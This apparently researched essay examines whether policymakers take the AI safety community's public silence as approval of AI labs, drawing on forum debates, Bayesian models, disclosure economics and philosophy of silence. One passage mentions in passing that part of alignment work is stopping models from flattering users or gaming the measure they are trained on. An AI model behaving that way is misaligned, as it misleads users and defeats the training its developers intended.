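# Do policymakers read the AI safety community's silence as approval of AI labs?

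## What exactly is the claim, and who disputes it?

The AI safety community is the loose group of people who work on the risk that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, including human extinction. It includes academics, evaluators who test models, advocacy groups, funders, and safety staff at the companies that build the most capable systems. Those companies, called labs here, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. "Policymakers" here means legislators and their aides, ministers, civil servants and regulators. The community long dealt with them mostly in private. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a closed-door discussion among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach directly.

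Some members of the community argue that its public silence also matters. They say that when a lab acts and the experts don't object, officials conclude that the experts approve. The lab may have published a safety framework, which is a policy on the safeguards it will apply at each level of model capability. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP, and people often use that name for all such frameworks. The lab may also have released a model or taken a position on a bill, as several labs did on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risk from large models, which the governor vetoed.

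For the claim to be true of any one of these acts, four things have to happen:

1. The official notices that nobody objected.
2. The official assumes that anyone who did object would have spoken.
3. The official infers that the silent experts think the act acceptable.
4. The official acts on that inference, for instance by dropping a question or an amendment.

The claim fails if any one of its steps fails. An official who has never heard of the experts, or of the lab's framework, infers nothing from their silence, though the resulting inaction may look the same from outside. The claim is about what officials do, so it could be true even if their reasoning is foolish.

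### The complaint of 2023

*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (24 October 2023), by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the London AI company Conjecture, is the best-known early version of the claim. Both wanted work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) to stop. They kept hearing from investors, politicians and safety people that stopping would be good but isn't feasible, and that asking for something extreme makes people take the speaker less seriously on what is feasible. On this reasoning, it is better to push for feasible measures and be tactical, short of stating outright falsehoods. Leahy and Alfour called such tactics lying whenever they predictably leave others with false beliefs, whatever the speaker's intentions.

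Their main example was the RSP. They wrote that many experts endorsed RSPs much more loudly than they stated their private belief that a saner world would already have halted. The two men said this hurt them in meetings, where people repeatedly told them that they were a minority and that most of the community thought scaling (training ever larger models) could acceptably continue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used the RSP to frame a moratorium as the extreme position. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, had described its version of the policy as a "pragmatic middle ground". They said the companies racing to build AGI used all this against them. They added that "the loudest silence" came from Paul Christiano, ARC's founder and one of the people behind the RSP idea.

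Most of this is a complaint about praise. An official who hears that respected researchers back RSPs is responding to something they said, and doesn't have to notice an absence or guess who would have spoken up. The official's mistake, if it is one, is treating approval of a safeguard as approval of the activity it is meant to contain. Reading silence as approval is a different error, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

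The complaint is also about something that really was left unsaid, the sentence "and I would rather we stopped". Leahy and Alfour thought officials learned of this silence from labs' advocates, who would point out that the serious people weren't asking for a halt. That seems more likely than officials keeping track of who has not spoken. But Leahy and Alfour named no official and no meeting, and they were parties to the dispute. In the comments, Eric Neyman, a colleague of Christiano's, pointed to Control AI, a campaign against RSPs that had sent a truck with a video screen around London's Parliament Square. The campaign's website soon listed a director who also worked at Conjecture.

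### The complaint of 2025

Two years later the dispute turned to people inside the labs. On 19 September 2025, Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau posted *Safety researchers should take a public stance* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the community argues. The post addressed people who join a lab to make it safer while believing that the race between labs is unacceptably likely to end in disaster. Bagiński and Buteau argued that these people should say in public that a saner world would coordinate not to build these systems until it knew how to do so safely. They argued that those with influence should also press their lab to let staff speak without retaliation, and announce it if they failed. They wanted the rest of the community to be "deeply skeptical" of the motives of people who join and keep quiet.

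The clearest argument on record about the claim is in the post's comments. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt, supported the post. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind that studies what goes on inside models, disagreed and said he would not comply with its request.

Soares argued that labs use alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, as a main excuse for continuing their risky work. As long as the people doing that research stay and say little, the labs have what he called "the implicit approval of alignment researchers", which he thought should not be traded away lightly. If those researchers all resigned at once and cited the AI race as their reason, he thought, policymakers would be much more likely to stop and ask what was happening.

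In the 2025 dispute, Soares wanted researchers to object to the AI race as a whole, so the silence at issue was broader than silence about a particular framework, release or bill. A researcher might criticize one model release but oppose a halt, or support a halt but have no objection to a particular release. The 2023 dispute was about a specific kind of lab policy, but it was mostly about praise for that policy rather than silence. So neither dispute is quite about the four-step claim.

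### Whether officials notice

Nanda's first objection was that hardly anyone would notice if lab staff did speak. Most safety researchers have no public profile. He doubted that more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, would ever call for everyone to be shut down, and he did not expect a handful to matter when Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, was already sounding the alarm. (He wrote this before July 2026, when staff of several labs signed a public letter. As Fortune (2026) reported, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, which is a good deal milder than asking to be shut down. Some went further on their own account, among them OpenAI's Leo Gao, whom Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted calling for a coordinated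 slowdown.)

His second, less obvious point was that officials cannot tell which employees do safety work. Much of the ordinary work of turning a raw model into a product is getting it to do what people want when that is hard to specify, for example by stopping it from flattering users or gaming the measure it is trained on. A lab could easily present the people who do this as alignment researchers. Most of them don't think much about catastrophic risk and would not resign over it. Even if the worried ones walked out en masse, the lab would still have a safety team to show visitors.

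This is a strong argument against the literal claim, since an official who can't pick out the safety staff can't notice that they have kept quiet. It is weaker against Soares's view, because the approval he had in mind comes from the visible existence of a safety team, and Nanda had just explained how easily a lab can supply one. If officials can't tell a worried researcher from an untroubled engineer, they may even stay reassured after the researcher leaves.

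Soares argued that people notice the missing statement. He said staff who say "there's lots of risk" sound quite different from staff who say they would rather the government stopped everyone, themselves included. People would expect anyone who held the second view to say so, which makes its absence "conspicuous", and he reported hearing this reaction from several elected officials. Nanda asked to hear more about those conversations and said he remained sceptical without those details.

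### Whether an objector would have spoken

Whether the silent expert works for a lab matters most at the second step, because employers restrict what lab staff may say. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* dates the tightening at DeepMind and OpenAI to around 2022, and a former OpenAI employee told the publication of an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through drafts. Nanda, describing the same pressure from the inside, said that company press offices often require the right to edit a podcast and that an employee who causes a mess will stop getting permission to appear.

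Nanda therefore argued that audiences should assume that anyone speaking to a large public on behalf of a large company is not fully speaking their mind. An official who followed this rule would infer nothing from a lab researcher's silence. But Nanda conceded that not everyone follows it, and that someone who took his own recent podcast interview as the whole of his opinion might "make some incorrect inferences". He considered this a real downside, but one worth accepting. This concession is important because the claim's most careful critic is granting that people do sometimes expect candour where they shouldn't.

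He also weighed the risk of losing influence. Public statements that embarrass a lab may lead its senior people to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers", which makes it harder to get safer techniques adopted or to be heard when a big decision comes. Soares replied that if a lab withdrew a researcher's permission to speak because they had mentioned in passing that stopping would be better, the researcher would probably do more good by leaving and saying why. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind agreed with Soares. He recalled a "vague miasma of fear" about talking publicly, and in hindsight could often find nothing concrete behind it.

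The argument from influence is compatible with all four steps. Officials might misread the silence exactly as Soares feared, and Nanda could still be right that staying quiet does more good on balance. The argument does give a reason why an objector might say nothing. That makes the official's assumption false, but officials may still make it.

Outside experts have no press office to answer to, so an official has better grounds for expecting them to speak, but they hold back too. Eli Tyre, who had talked to a number of policy people while evaluating a grant, commented on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* that many of them argue for regulation by pointing to AI-designed bioweapons. Tyre wrote that they believe in that risk but worry more about an AI takeover, which they leave out because they expect to lose credibility. Tyre thought this was normal in politics, and would call it a lie only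 if they understated their view when asked directly.

Even a direct question does not always reveal what an expert believes. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied to Tyre by citing a Senate hearing at which Senator Gary Peters asked what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter in the near future. Jason Matheny, then head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, began his reply with "I don't know" and went on to discuss audits and supply chains. Habryka thought this answer poorly reflected what Matheny believed. Another commenter, Arthur Conmy, at first thought the answer was about timing, but came to think that Matheny had deliberately avoided the subject of risk.

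People who notice a silence sometimes ask about it. Holden Karnofsky wrote at the start of *We're Not Ready* (2023) that a number of people had told him it would help if he said publicly whether he favoured a pause. He had been helping to get RSPs adopted, and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. These people evidently did not take his silence on a pause as an answer, though he did not say whether any of them were officials.

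### Whether silence means approval

The replies to Leahy and Alfour in 2023 were mostly about the inference itself, and the two main ones pull in opposite directions.

One objection is that backing a second-best policy is not deceit. On the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Leahy and Alfour's essay, a commenter named Daniel argued that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance, as long as they don't conceal their preference for $20 elsewhere. Likewise, someone can think a perfect society would pause and still promote RSPs in this one. If that is right, an official who takes support for RSPs to mean that the supporters are content with scaling is mistaken.

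Christiano is the obvious example. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), which he wrote the week before the essay named him, he argued that voluntary RSPs made effective regulation more likely, and that he would have serious reservations about them if he thought the opposite. He also wrote that a durable, global, enforced pause that covered hardware would reduce risk further, though he thought it costly and politically difficult. Replying to Leahy and Alfour, he said that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. The views behind the "loudest silence" were by then public, though few officials would look for them.

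The other reply is that the silent experts may disagree with the people who want a halt. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy (then a large funder of the field) or in the labs' safety teams actually believed the statement that Leahy and Alfour wanted them to publish, and worried that such demands would turn "genuine disagreement" into "secret dishonesty". If the experts say nothing because they find the lab's course acceptable, then officials who read their silence as approval are right. So this reply, which people often offer as a rebuttal of the claim, is closer to a defence of the officials.

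Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who disclosed friendly ties with several of the criticized groups, disputed Leahy and Alfour's account of what others believed. He put the chance of catastrophe at roughly 35%, though he cautioned that he hadn't thought carefully about the number. He thought RSPs could bring it below 5% if a regulator required them and developers implemented them well, partly by stopping development where necessary. He also pointed out that "pause" covers very different policies. Halting only larger training runs might do little good, while halting chip production might do a lot but be extremely hard to arrange. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said on the record that he would press a magic button to stop all AGI progress for 50 years. He still didn't think experts should call on governments for a generic pause, because he did not expect the resulting policy to be good.

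The lab staff who answered Bagiński and Buteau in 2025 were just as divided. One Anthropic employee who worked on making models more capable was about 70% confident that a global moratorium of several decades would be a substantial improvement on the present course. An OpenAI employee called the odds of AI killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades "tiny" and opposed a pause. The respondents chose to reply to a forum post, so their answers don't show how many of their colleagues hold either view.

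Greenblatt said that calling RSPs a pragmatic middle ground did not imply there were no better options. Joe Collman replied that even a defensible choice of words can leave a wrong impression, and that using this phrase without any argument about the alternatives loosely suggests a pause is not worth discussing. Greenblatt then softened his claim to "doesn't strongly imply" and agreed that ARC should have noted that its conclusion wasn't obvious.

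Much of the 2023 discussion was about whether any of this counts as "lying". *On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up by one of the essay's authors, complained about readers who insisted that lies of omission are not lies. A participant in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023), who had moved to Washington and grown more sympathetic to those working with government, agreed that unstated beliefs make honesty harder for everyone else but thought the talk of lying and cowardice was mistaken. The word hardly matters for what officials infer, because an innocent omission can mislead them as much as a deliberate one.

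### Whether officials would act differently

Nanda's remaining argument was that breaking the silence would only add voices to an existing dispute. Officials who follow the subject already know that some eminent scientists call the race madness and others don't. Even if half of all lab safety staff took a harder line than their employers, many of the rest would sincerely disagree, and officials would still face "a mess of disagreement". This counts against the claim that officials read silence as approval, as well as against the case for speaking out, because officials who know that experts are divided have no consensus to read into the silence. But the argument applies only to officials who have heard of the dispute. Nanda also thought a ban on AGI was politically out of reach, so even an official who understood the researchers perfectly might not act.

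Another participant in the thread doubted that officials respond to expert candour at all. He said attitudes in Washington had shifted after the release of ChatGPT let people see for themselves what AI could do, which looked to him like a response to evidence of capability. The shift would support Soares better, he said, if it could be traced to the open letters of 2023, but he did not know how far it could.

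Soares expected governments to respond somewhat more sanely the better they understood the danger, and his case did not depend on a ban being likely. He gave the example of states that, without a treaty, sabotage one another's projects out of fear for their own survival. He also hoped for change within the labs. If twelve respected people spoke up inside one company, he thought, their colleagues would feel able to say more, and in time the head of the lab would find it easier to speak up too. Nanda preferred that aim to the public one and suggested internal memos as the safer way to pursue it. Neither man cited a vote, bill or regulatory decision that had depended on what the researchers left unsaid.

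## When is silence evidence of approval?

An official who hears no objection to a lab's framework learns something from the silence only if an expert who disliked the framework might well have objected. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much the official learns. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates of how AI experts behave.

### One silent expert

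Suppose the official wants to know whether a particular expert approves of the framework, and starts out thinking approval and disapproval equally likely. If she approves, she never objects. If she disapproves, she stays silent with probability s and otherwise objects. When he hears nothing, the probability that she approves is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × s) = 1 / (1 + s)

If the chance that a disapprover stays silent (s) is 0.3, most disapprovers would have spoken, so a person's silence raises the probability that they approve from 50% to 77%. If s is 0.8, silence raises it only to 56%.

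The formula implies that silence is some evidence of approval unless every disapprover would have kept quiet. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) similarly argues that, under plausible assumptions, absence of evidence is evidence of absence, contrary to the familiar motto. People who say that silence proves nothing are therefore technically wrong, but when s is high, the evidence is too weak to matter in practice.

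The official has to guess s. If he assumes 0.3 when the truth is 0.8, he will be 77% confident that silence means approval when the evidence supports only 56%. The claim is that officials make this mistake because they overestimate how freely experts speak. Nanda advised audiences to assume that lab staff are not fully speaking their minds, which in effect means setting s close to 1.

The official's starting belief also matters. Silence multiplies the odds he gives to the expert approving by 1/s. If s is 0.8, an official who was 80% sure that the expert approved becomes 83% sure, and one who was 20% sure becomes 24% sure. The first official may well say afterwards that the experts seem happy with the framework, but he would have said much the same before he listened for objections, so his remark is poor evidence that the silence persuaded him.

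The example so far assumes that the expert either approves or disapproves, but many experts will not have read the framework. Suppose she is equally likely to approve, to disapprove or to have no view, and that people with no view never object. If s is 0.3 and she stays silent, there is a 43% chance that she approves, a 43% chance that she has no view and a 13% chance that she disapproves. The official can fairly conclude that she probably doesn't object, but not that she approves.

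People who approve may also speak up to praise. Suppose an expert is equally likely to approve or disapprove, and stays silent half the time if she approves and 80% of the time if she disapproves. Her silence then lowers the probability that she approves from 50% to 38%. In 2023 a number of respected researchers praised RSPs, and an official who had noticed this could reasonably have inferred that those who said nothing were less convinced. Bac's *Opinion Expressions under Social Sanctions* models a debate in which people face informal sanctions if either their words or their silence mark them as members of a minority. A dissenter may face sanctions even when she says nothing, because the audience can guess why.

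### Objections that never arrive

The expert may object where the official will never see it, such as on a specialist forum. If d is the chance that an objection reaches the official, a disapproving expert appears silent to him with probability 1 − (1 − s) × d, which replaces s in the formula.

The effect is large. Suppose the experts are candid, with s at 0.3, but only one objection in ten reaches the official. Then 93% of disapprovers look silent to him, and hearing nothing raises the probability of approval only to 52%. An official who is far from the discussion should infer almost nothing from silence and should not assume he would have heard objections, because the experts may be complaining loudly to each other.

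To infer that something is absent, people need to know that they would have detected it if it were there. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* gives the example of a shopper looking for durian, a strong-smelling fruit. She smells nothing and concludes that the shop has none, then sniffs a mandarin to check that her nose is working. An official could run a similar check by asking whether his office has ever received an objection from these experts about anything. If it hasn't, he can infer very little from their silence about one framework.

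### Ten silent experts

Officials are more likely to think about "the experts" than about one of them. Suppose there are ten experts, who either all approve or all disapprove. If they disapprove, and each independently stays silent with probability s = 0.8, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Their joint silence is therefore strong evidence of approval, raising its probability to 90%, even though one person's silence is almost no evidence.

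That calculation assumes that each of the ten decides independently whether to speak. If one shared reason, such as a common employer's rule on public statements, decides whether all ten speak or none do, ten silences carry no more information than one, and the probability falls back to 56%.

Reality probably lies somewhere in between. Suppose that half the time a shared reason keeps every disapprover quiet, and that otherwise each stays silent independently with probability 0.6. Any one disapprover is still silent 80% of the time. But the probability of approval is now about 67% whether ten people are silent or a thousand. Past a certain point, the shared reason is the only plausible alternative to approval, and more silent people do nothing to rule it out. An official who sees that many experts have not objected should therefore ask whether they share a reason to stay quiet.

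A group's silence is also weaker evidence of approval when some objections go unheard. Suppose the ten decide independently whether to speak, and each would stay silent despite disapproving with probability s = 0.8. If only one objection in ten reaches the official, their apparent silence implies a 55% chance that they approve, instead of 90%.

The example also assumed that the ten experts agree with one another, but the disputes of 2023 and 2025 showed that the safety community is divided. Suppose instead that, before we observe any silence, each expert independently has a 50% chance of approving. With s at 0.8, each silent expert is 56% likely to approve, but the chance that all ten approve is about 0.3%. An official who concludes from "nobody objected" that "they all think it's fine" is then almost certainly wrong, even though each expert's silence is weak evidence of approval.

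### Rare objections and common silence

A person who reasons consistently cannot expect, before looking, that the evidence will push him in a particular direction. If he could, he should have moved already. His possible later beliefs, each weighted by how likely he is to end up with it, must average out to his present one. In the case of one expert who either approves or disapproves, with an official who starts at 50% and hears every objection, this gives:

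| s | How often he hears nothing | Probability of approval after silence | Probability of approval after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 91% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 77% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 67% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 56% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 97.5% | 51% | 0% |

When s is 0.8, the official hears nothing nine times out of ten, and each time his estimate that the experts approve rises by less than six percentage points. The tenth time he hears an objection, and his estimate falls by fifty points, to zero. It falls that far only because we assume that approvers never object. So if experts rarely speak, a reasonable official will learn little from their silence and a lot when one of them does object. This makes it hard to argue both that experts are too frightened to speak and that officials are right to take their silence as strong approval. It fits better with the view that officials misjudge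 how frightened the experts are.

People who count every outcome in their favour break the same rule. Read the Sequences' *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* gives an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then a senior official in California, testified to a congressional hearing about Japanese-Americans. When a questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage, Warren answered that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" and that it convinced him sabotage was coming. He would surely have counted actual sabotage as evidence too. A campaigner who says that experts' objections show how alarmed they are, and that their silence shows how afraid they are to admit it, makes the same mistake, because at least one of the two has to count against him, if only slightly.

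### A seller's silence and a critic's

In a well-known economic argument, buyers can infer everything a seller knows about his goods from his silence, and what they infer is bad news. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. Suppose a seller's goods have a quality from 1 to 5, with each level equally likely, and buyers pay according to the quality they expect. The seller knows the quality and can either prove it at no cost or say nothing.

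If every seller said nothing, buyers would expect the average quality, which is 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would then gain by proving it. Once they do, buyers know that a silent seller has a 1, a 2 or a 3, so they expect 2, and the seller with a 3 now gains by disclosing too. Buyers then expect 1.5 from those still silent, so the seller with a 2 also discloses. Only the seller with a 1 has no reason to disclose, and buyers assume that any silent seller has the worst goods. Economists call this process unravelling.

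The argument requires that buyers know the seller has the information, that disclosing it costs almost nothing, and that buyers can check what he discloses. Most importantly, each seller must want buyers to think as well of him as the facts allow, because this motive leads the sellers with the most favorable information to disclose first, then those with the next most favorable, and so on down.

Unlike a seller, who profits by revealing good news about himself and hides the bad, a critic of a lab holds bad news about somebody else. If she reveals it, the public gets most of the benefit, while she may lose access or a job. The seller with the best goods speaks first, but the critic with the most damaging knowledge may not, because she may have the most to lose if she works at the lab. She also usually can't prove her point as a seller can prove the weight of a parcel, because she is judging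 risks from systems that may not exist yet. And the official often can't tell whether she has looked into the matter at all.

If speaking had no downside and every critic wanted to be heard, all disapprovers would speak, so s would fall to zero and silence would mean approval. This is the unravelling argument applied to critics. It fails if speaking has any real downside, because some disapprovers then stay quiet and observers can't tell them from people who are content.

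The original argument applies to a lab that declines to publish its own test results. An official who knows that the lab ran the tests and could easily release the results can reasonably suspect that they were poor. It would be odd for him to ignore the lab's silence but be reassured by the silence of its critics, who have much less to gain by speaking.

### What people infer in experiments

In the laboratory, people fall short of full unravelling. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a simple game in which a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about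 undisclosed information when they did not get repeated feedback on what silent senders had withheld.

The experiment doesn't settle which way officials would err in interpreting experts' silence. The receivers drew too weak a conclusion from silence. If officials did the same with critics, they would infer too little approval, which would weaken the claim. Another reading is that the receivers didn't think hard enough about why a person in the sender's position would say nothing. An official with that habit might never ask how speaking could hurt a lab employee, and would overestimate approval. The point about feedback more likely applies to officials, because they seldom find out what a silent expert thought of a framework and so have little chance to correct a bad guess.

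Other experiments suggest that people can reason sensibly about missing evidence. In *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, Hsu, Horng and colleagues (2017) studied what people conclude when an event has not happened, which could mean that it never will or only that it hasn't yet. Two experiments varied how much people should expect the absence. A simple Bayesian model, in which an unexpected absence is more informative than an expected one, fitted people's judgements. By the same logic, an official should learn more from the silence of someone who usually complains about labs than from the silence of someone who never comments.

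The reason for the absence also matters. In *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) asked 100 university students to imagine they were scientists finding out which animals on an unexplored island had "plaxium blood". Every student saw 20 small birds that had it. The experimenters told half of the students that the team had sampled only small birds, for lack of time and resources, and told the other half that the team had included only animals that passed a screening test for plaxium blood.

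Under the second story, the absence of other animals is informative, because if mice or lizards had plaxium blood, some of them should have passed the screening and turned up in the sample. Under the first story, nobody had looked at mice or lizards, so their absence isn't evidence that they lack plaxium blood. Both groups of students saw the same birds, but those who heard the screening story were less willing to extend the property to other animals. Three further experiments found the same effect. Some students in each group also saw five other animals without plaxium blood. Hayes and colleagues had predicted that this would shrink the difference between the groups, because it showed students directly what those who heard the screening story could already infer, and the results fitted the prediction.

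Their model closely resembles the one for the silent expert. They gave each possible observation a value of 1 if it could reach the learner and 0 if something censored it, then multiplied the usual probability of seeing that observation by this value. They noted that values in between would also work, and d takes such a value when only some objections get through. An official who knows that a press office vets what lab staff say is like a student who knows that the team looked only at small birds.

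However, the students had been told how the sample was selected, while an official usually has to work that out. The experiments also involved mechanical limits on what people could see, whereas an expert decides whether to speak. *The Dog that Didn't Bark*, a 2023 review of this research, lists two open issues that are relevant to officials: whether it matters if people learn how a sample was selected before or after they see it, and how much individuals differ in such reasoning. It is unclear, then, whether an official who hears about a lab's gag rule only after forming a view would revise it.

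An official has to notice silence before inferring anything from it. *Making Absence Visible* (2026) summarizes research on the feature-positive effect, the finding that people detect things that are present more readily than things that are absent. People often overlook missing information unless somebody prompts them or they have a reference for what is normal, and they judge absence more slowly and less confidently. This fits Leahy and Alfour's account, in which officials learn of the silence from labs' advocates. The advocates supply the prompt and can leave out the reasons a serious person might keep quiet.

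These studies show that people can account for why evidence is missing when they know the reason, and that in some settings they aren't suspicious enough when it is missing. None of the studies tested officials, and none tested how people interpret experts' silence.

### May a listener presume agreement?

The Bayesian model gives the official a probability that silence means approval. Philosophers have asked the slightly different question of whether he has a right to take silence as agreement unless he has a reason not to. Sanford Goldberg, a philosopher at Northwestern University, thinks people have that right in conversation.

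His colleague Jennifer Lackey, in *Silence and Objecting* (2018), quotes an early statement of his principle, which holds that competent speakers may assume by default that a listener who observes an assertion in a conversation and says nothing accepts it. They may assume this because conversation is a shared practice in which people cooperate and rely on one another to flag disagreement. Evidence of another explanation for the silence can cancel this entitlement. For example, if the listener is asleep or has a gun to her head, the speaker may no longer presume that she agrees.

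Goldberg's later book, *Conversational Pressure* (2020), puts the principle more cautiously. According to Klieber's *Conversational silence reconsidered* (2024), the book's version is that people may assume that someone who stays silent does not reject what was said. This is weaker than assuming that she accepts it. The difference matters considerably for officials, because an expert who has no opinion of a framework neither rejects nor endorses it.

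Even the stronger version of the principle doesn't fully support the claim, because it applies only to conversations in which the silent person heard the assertion and could have answered. If a lab's representative tells a private roundtable that the framework is adequate, and an expert at the table says nothing, an official in the room has some right to presume that she accepts this. If the lab puts the framework on its website and she never mentions it, there was no conversation for her to respond in. The official would need another reason to expect a reply, such as that she has commented publicly on every framework so far.

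Klieber disputes that any universal rule of this kind holds, even within conversation. She argues that silence sometimes fails to communicate assent even when nothing defeats the presumption that it does. *Silence, Dissent and Common Ground* (2021) offers one explanation of why the same silence can mean opposite things. Participants judge from cues how cooperative a conversation is, and on that basis assign one another a default attitude of assent, suspended judgement or dissent. They then take deliberate silence to express that default. On this account, an official who sees safety experts as the labs' partners will tend to interpret their silence as agreement, and one who sees them as the labs' opponents may interpret it as dissent.

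### People who are not free to speak

Philip Pettit argues that the freedom to speak lets silence carry meaning, an idea he set out in *Enfranchising Silence* (1994) and developed in a later essay, *Two Concepts of Free Speech*. When the law protects the right to speak, and everyone knows this, people gain a public status as persons with opinions of their own. Their silence becomes "enfranchised", so they can communicate a good deal by saying nothing, and they can't easily escape responsibility for what they leave unsaid. Pettit uses academic freedom as his example.

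The protection has to be secure. In Pettit's view, a person who escapes interference only because others are indifferent doesn't yet have freedom of speech in the sense he intends. By this standard, a tenured professor's silence is enfranchised, but a lab employee's may not be, even if her manager happens to be relaxed about what she posts. In the model, secure protection lowers s and lets the official know that s is low. The second effect matters because an employee might be free in practice while outsiders can't tell.

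The main objection to Goldberg's principle concerns people without such protection. Lackey argues that some of the most serious faults in his account arise because it is disconnected from the actual world. In *Speech in non-ideal conditions*, Tanesini similarly argues that idealized accounts of conversation neglect the differences in power that allow some people's words to take effect and not others'. She adds that a norm entitling listeners to presume acceptance helps to silence people with less power. If a subordinate is afraid to object and everyone may treat her silence as agreement, she can't state her view and others credit her with the opposite one.

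In his chapter *Silence Misinterpreted*, Goldberg accepts this objection's factual claim that under oppression silence typically reflects many things other than acceptance, but he still defends the presumption that silent people agree. He argues that the presumption helps to explain why such silencing is so widespread and what is wrong with it. If nobody presumed this, keeping people quiet would not make them falsely appear to agree. He also regards the presumption as part of the solution to silencing. He blames the harm partly on people who apply the presumption where they shouldn't, whereas Tanesini thinks the norm itself promotes the harm.

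Goldberg's and Tanesini's positions differ less for officials than they seem to. Goldberg would say that an official who knows a lab restricts its staff may not presume that silent staff agree with it, and Tanesini would say that he should not have presumed this even before learning of the restrictions. They disagree about an official who doesn't know about the restrictions. On Goldberg's view, he may be entitled to infer agreement, even though he is wrong. That would excuse his mistake, but he would still be misinformed, which is the experts' complaint.

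Speaking up may not solve the problem. Langton (2026), in *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech*, distinguishes silence as censorship from the failure to speak that comes from lacking a speech-act power, the standing to do something with words, such as a judge's power to pass sentence. If a junior employee publishes her criticism of a framework, officials might take it for a workplace grievance rather than an expert's objection. Her words have reached them, so d is not the obstacle.

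Not everyone who holds back is under pressure, though. *Self censorship for democrats* limits the political sense of self-censorship to silence explained by a troubling relationship of power or influence, and distinguishes it from prudence and tact. The formula ignores this distinction, since an employee who fears for her job and an independent adviser who is saving her influence for a later fight may have the same s. The distinction affects who is responsible when the official misreads their silence. The employee can say that she had no real choice, but the adviser chose not to object even though she was free to, and that freedom was the official's best reason to expect an objection from her.

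## How silent is the safety community, and why?

Much of the AI safety community criticizes labs loudly and often. Independent panels have graded the labs four times since November 2024, most recently in July for the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Seven academics and advocates sat on the latest panel. Anthropic came top with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and three other companies failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). No company scored above a C- on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling the very powerful systems the companies hope to build.

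The panel also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous thresholds. It urged Anthropic to reverse this change, which it had made in the third version of its RSP. One panellist, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Fortune (2025) reported that the December 2025 edition gave every company a D or an F on existential safety, although five of the eight had cooperated by answering a survey.

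The labs have plenty of other critics. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates labs' risk management, rated none better than "weak" in 2025. Leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that year. Control AI lobbies British parliamentarians for binding rules. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's new AI safety law, by releasing its latest coding model. OpenAI disputed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

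Few of these critics depend on a lab for a job or for early access to its models, while the quieter people often do. Lab safety staff seldom criticize their own employer in public. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which test labs' models for dangerous abilities, mostly publish findings about models rather than judgments of companies. Many research institutes leave it to individual scholars to take sides.

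Some people cross this line. Robert Trager of Oxford, who regularly advises industry leaders, sat on the 2026 panel. The institute publishes average scores and keeps individual grades confidential, which may make it easier for people in his position to take part. This confidentiality also prevents officials from learning whether a particular panellist thought a lab deserved a higher grade.

Some people in the AI safety field openly object to the labs. An official who knows this might still decide that the loud critics are a faction and that the quieter experts, who know the labs more closely, are content. Whether that inference is fair depends on why those experts are quiet.

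### Approval and honest disagreement

Some people in the community are quiet because they think a lab does more good than harm. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in late 2025 and published his reasons. He thought a leading lab could do useful things that outsiders can't, such as setting an example of how to test for danger and credibly sharing evidence of it. He judged that this outweighed Anthropic's part in speeding up the AI race, though he was less sure than he would have liked.

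Carlsmith worried that safety-minded people who join a lab signal more endorsement than they feel, and he wrote partly to prevent this. As far as he could tell, he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic, and he thought he might have pushed harder for regulation. He would not feel obliged to defend the company's conduct, or "to speak out every time" it did something he disagreed with. An official who has read this should infer almost nothing from his silence about a particular model release, because he has already said that he may stay silent even when he disapproves.

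Few employees publish anything like this, so officials usually can't distinguish approval of a lab from approval of its recent actions. They can reasonably assume that staff think better of the lab than outsiders do, since people who think a lab is harmful tend not to apply. But this selection affects everyone the lab hires, so the silence of a thousand employees shows mainly that the lab recruits people who are willing to work there.

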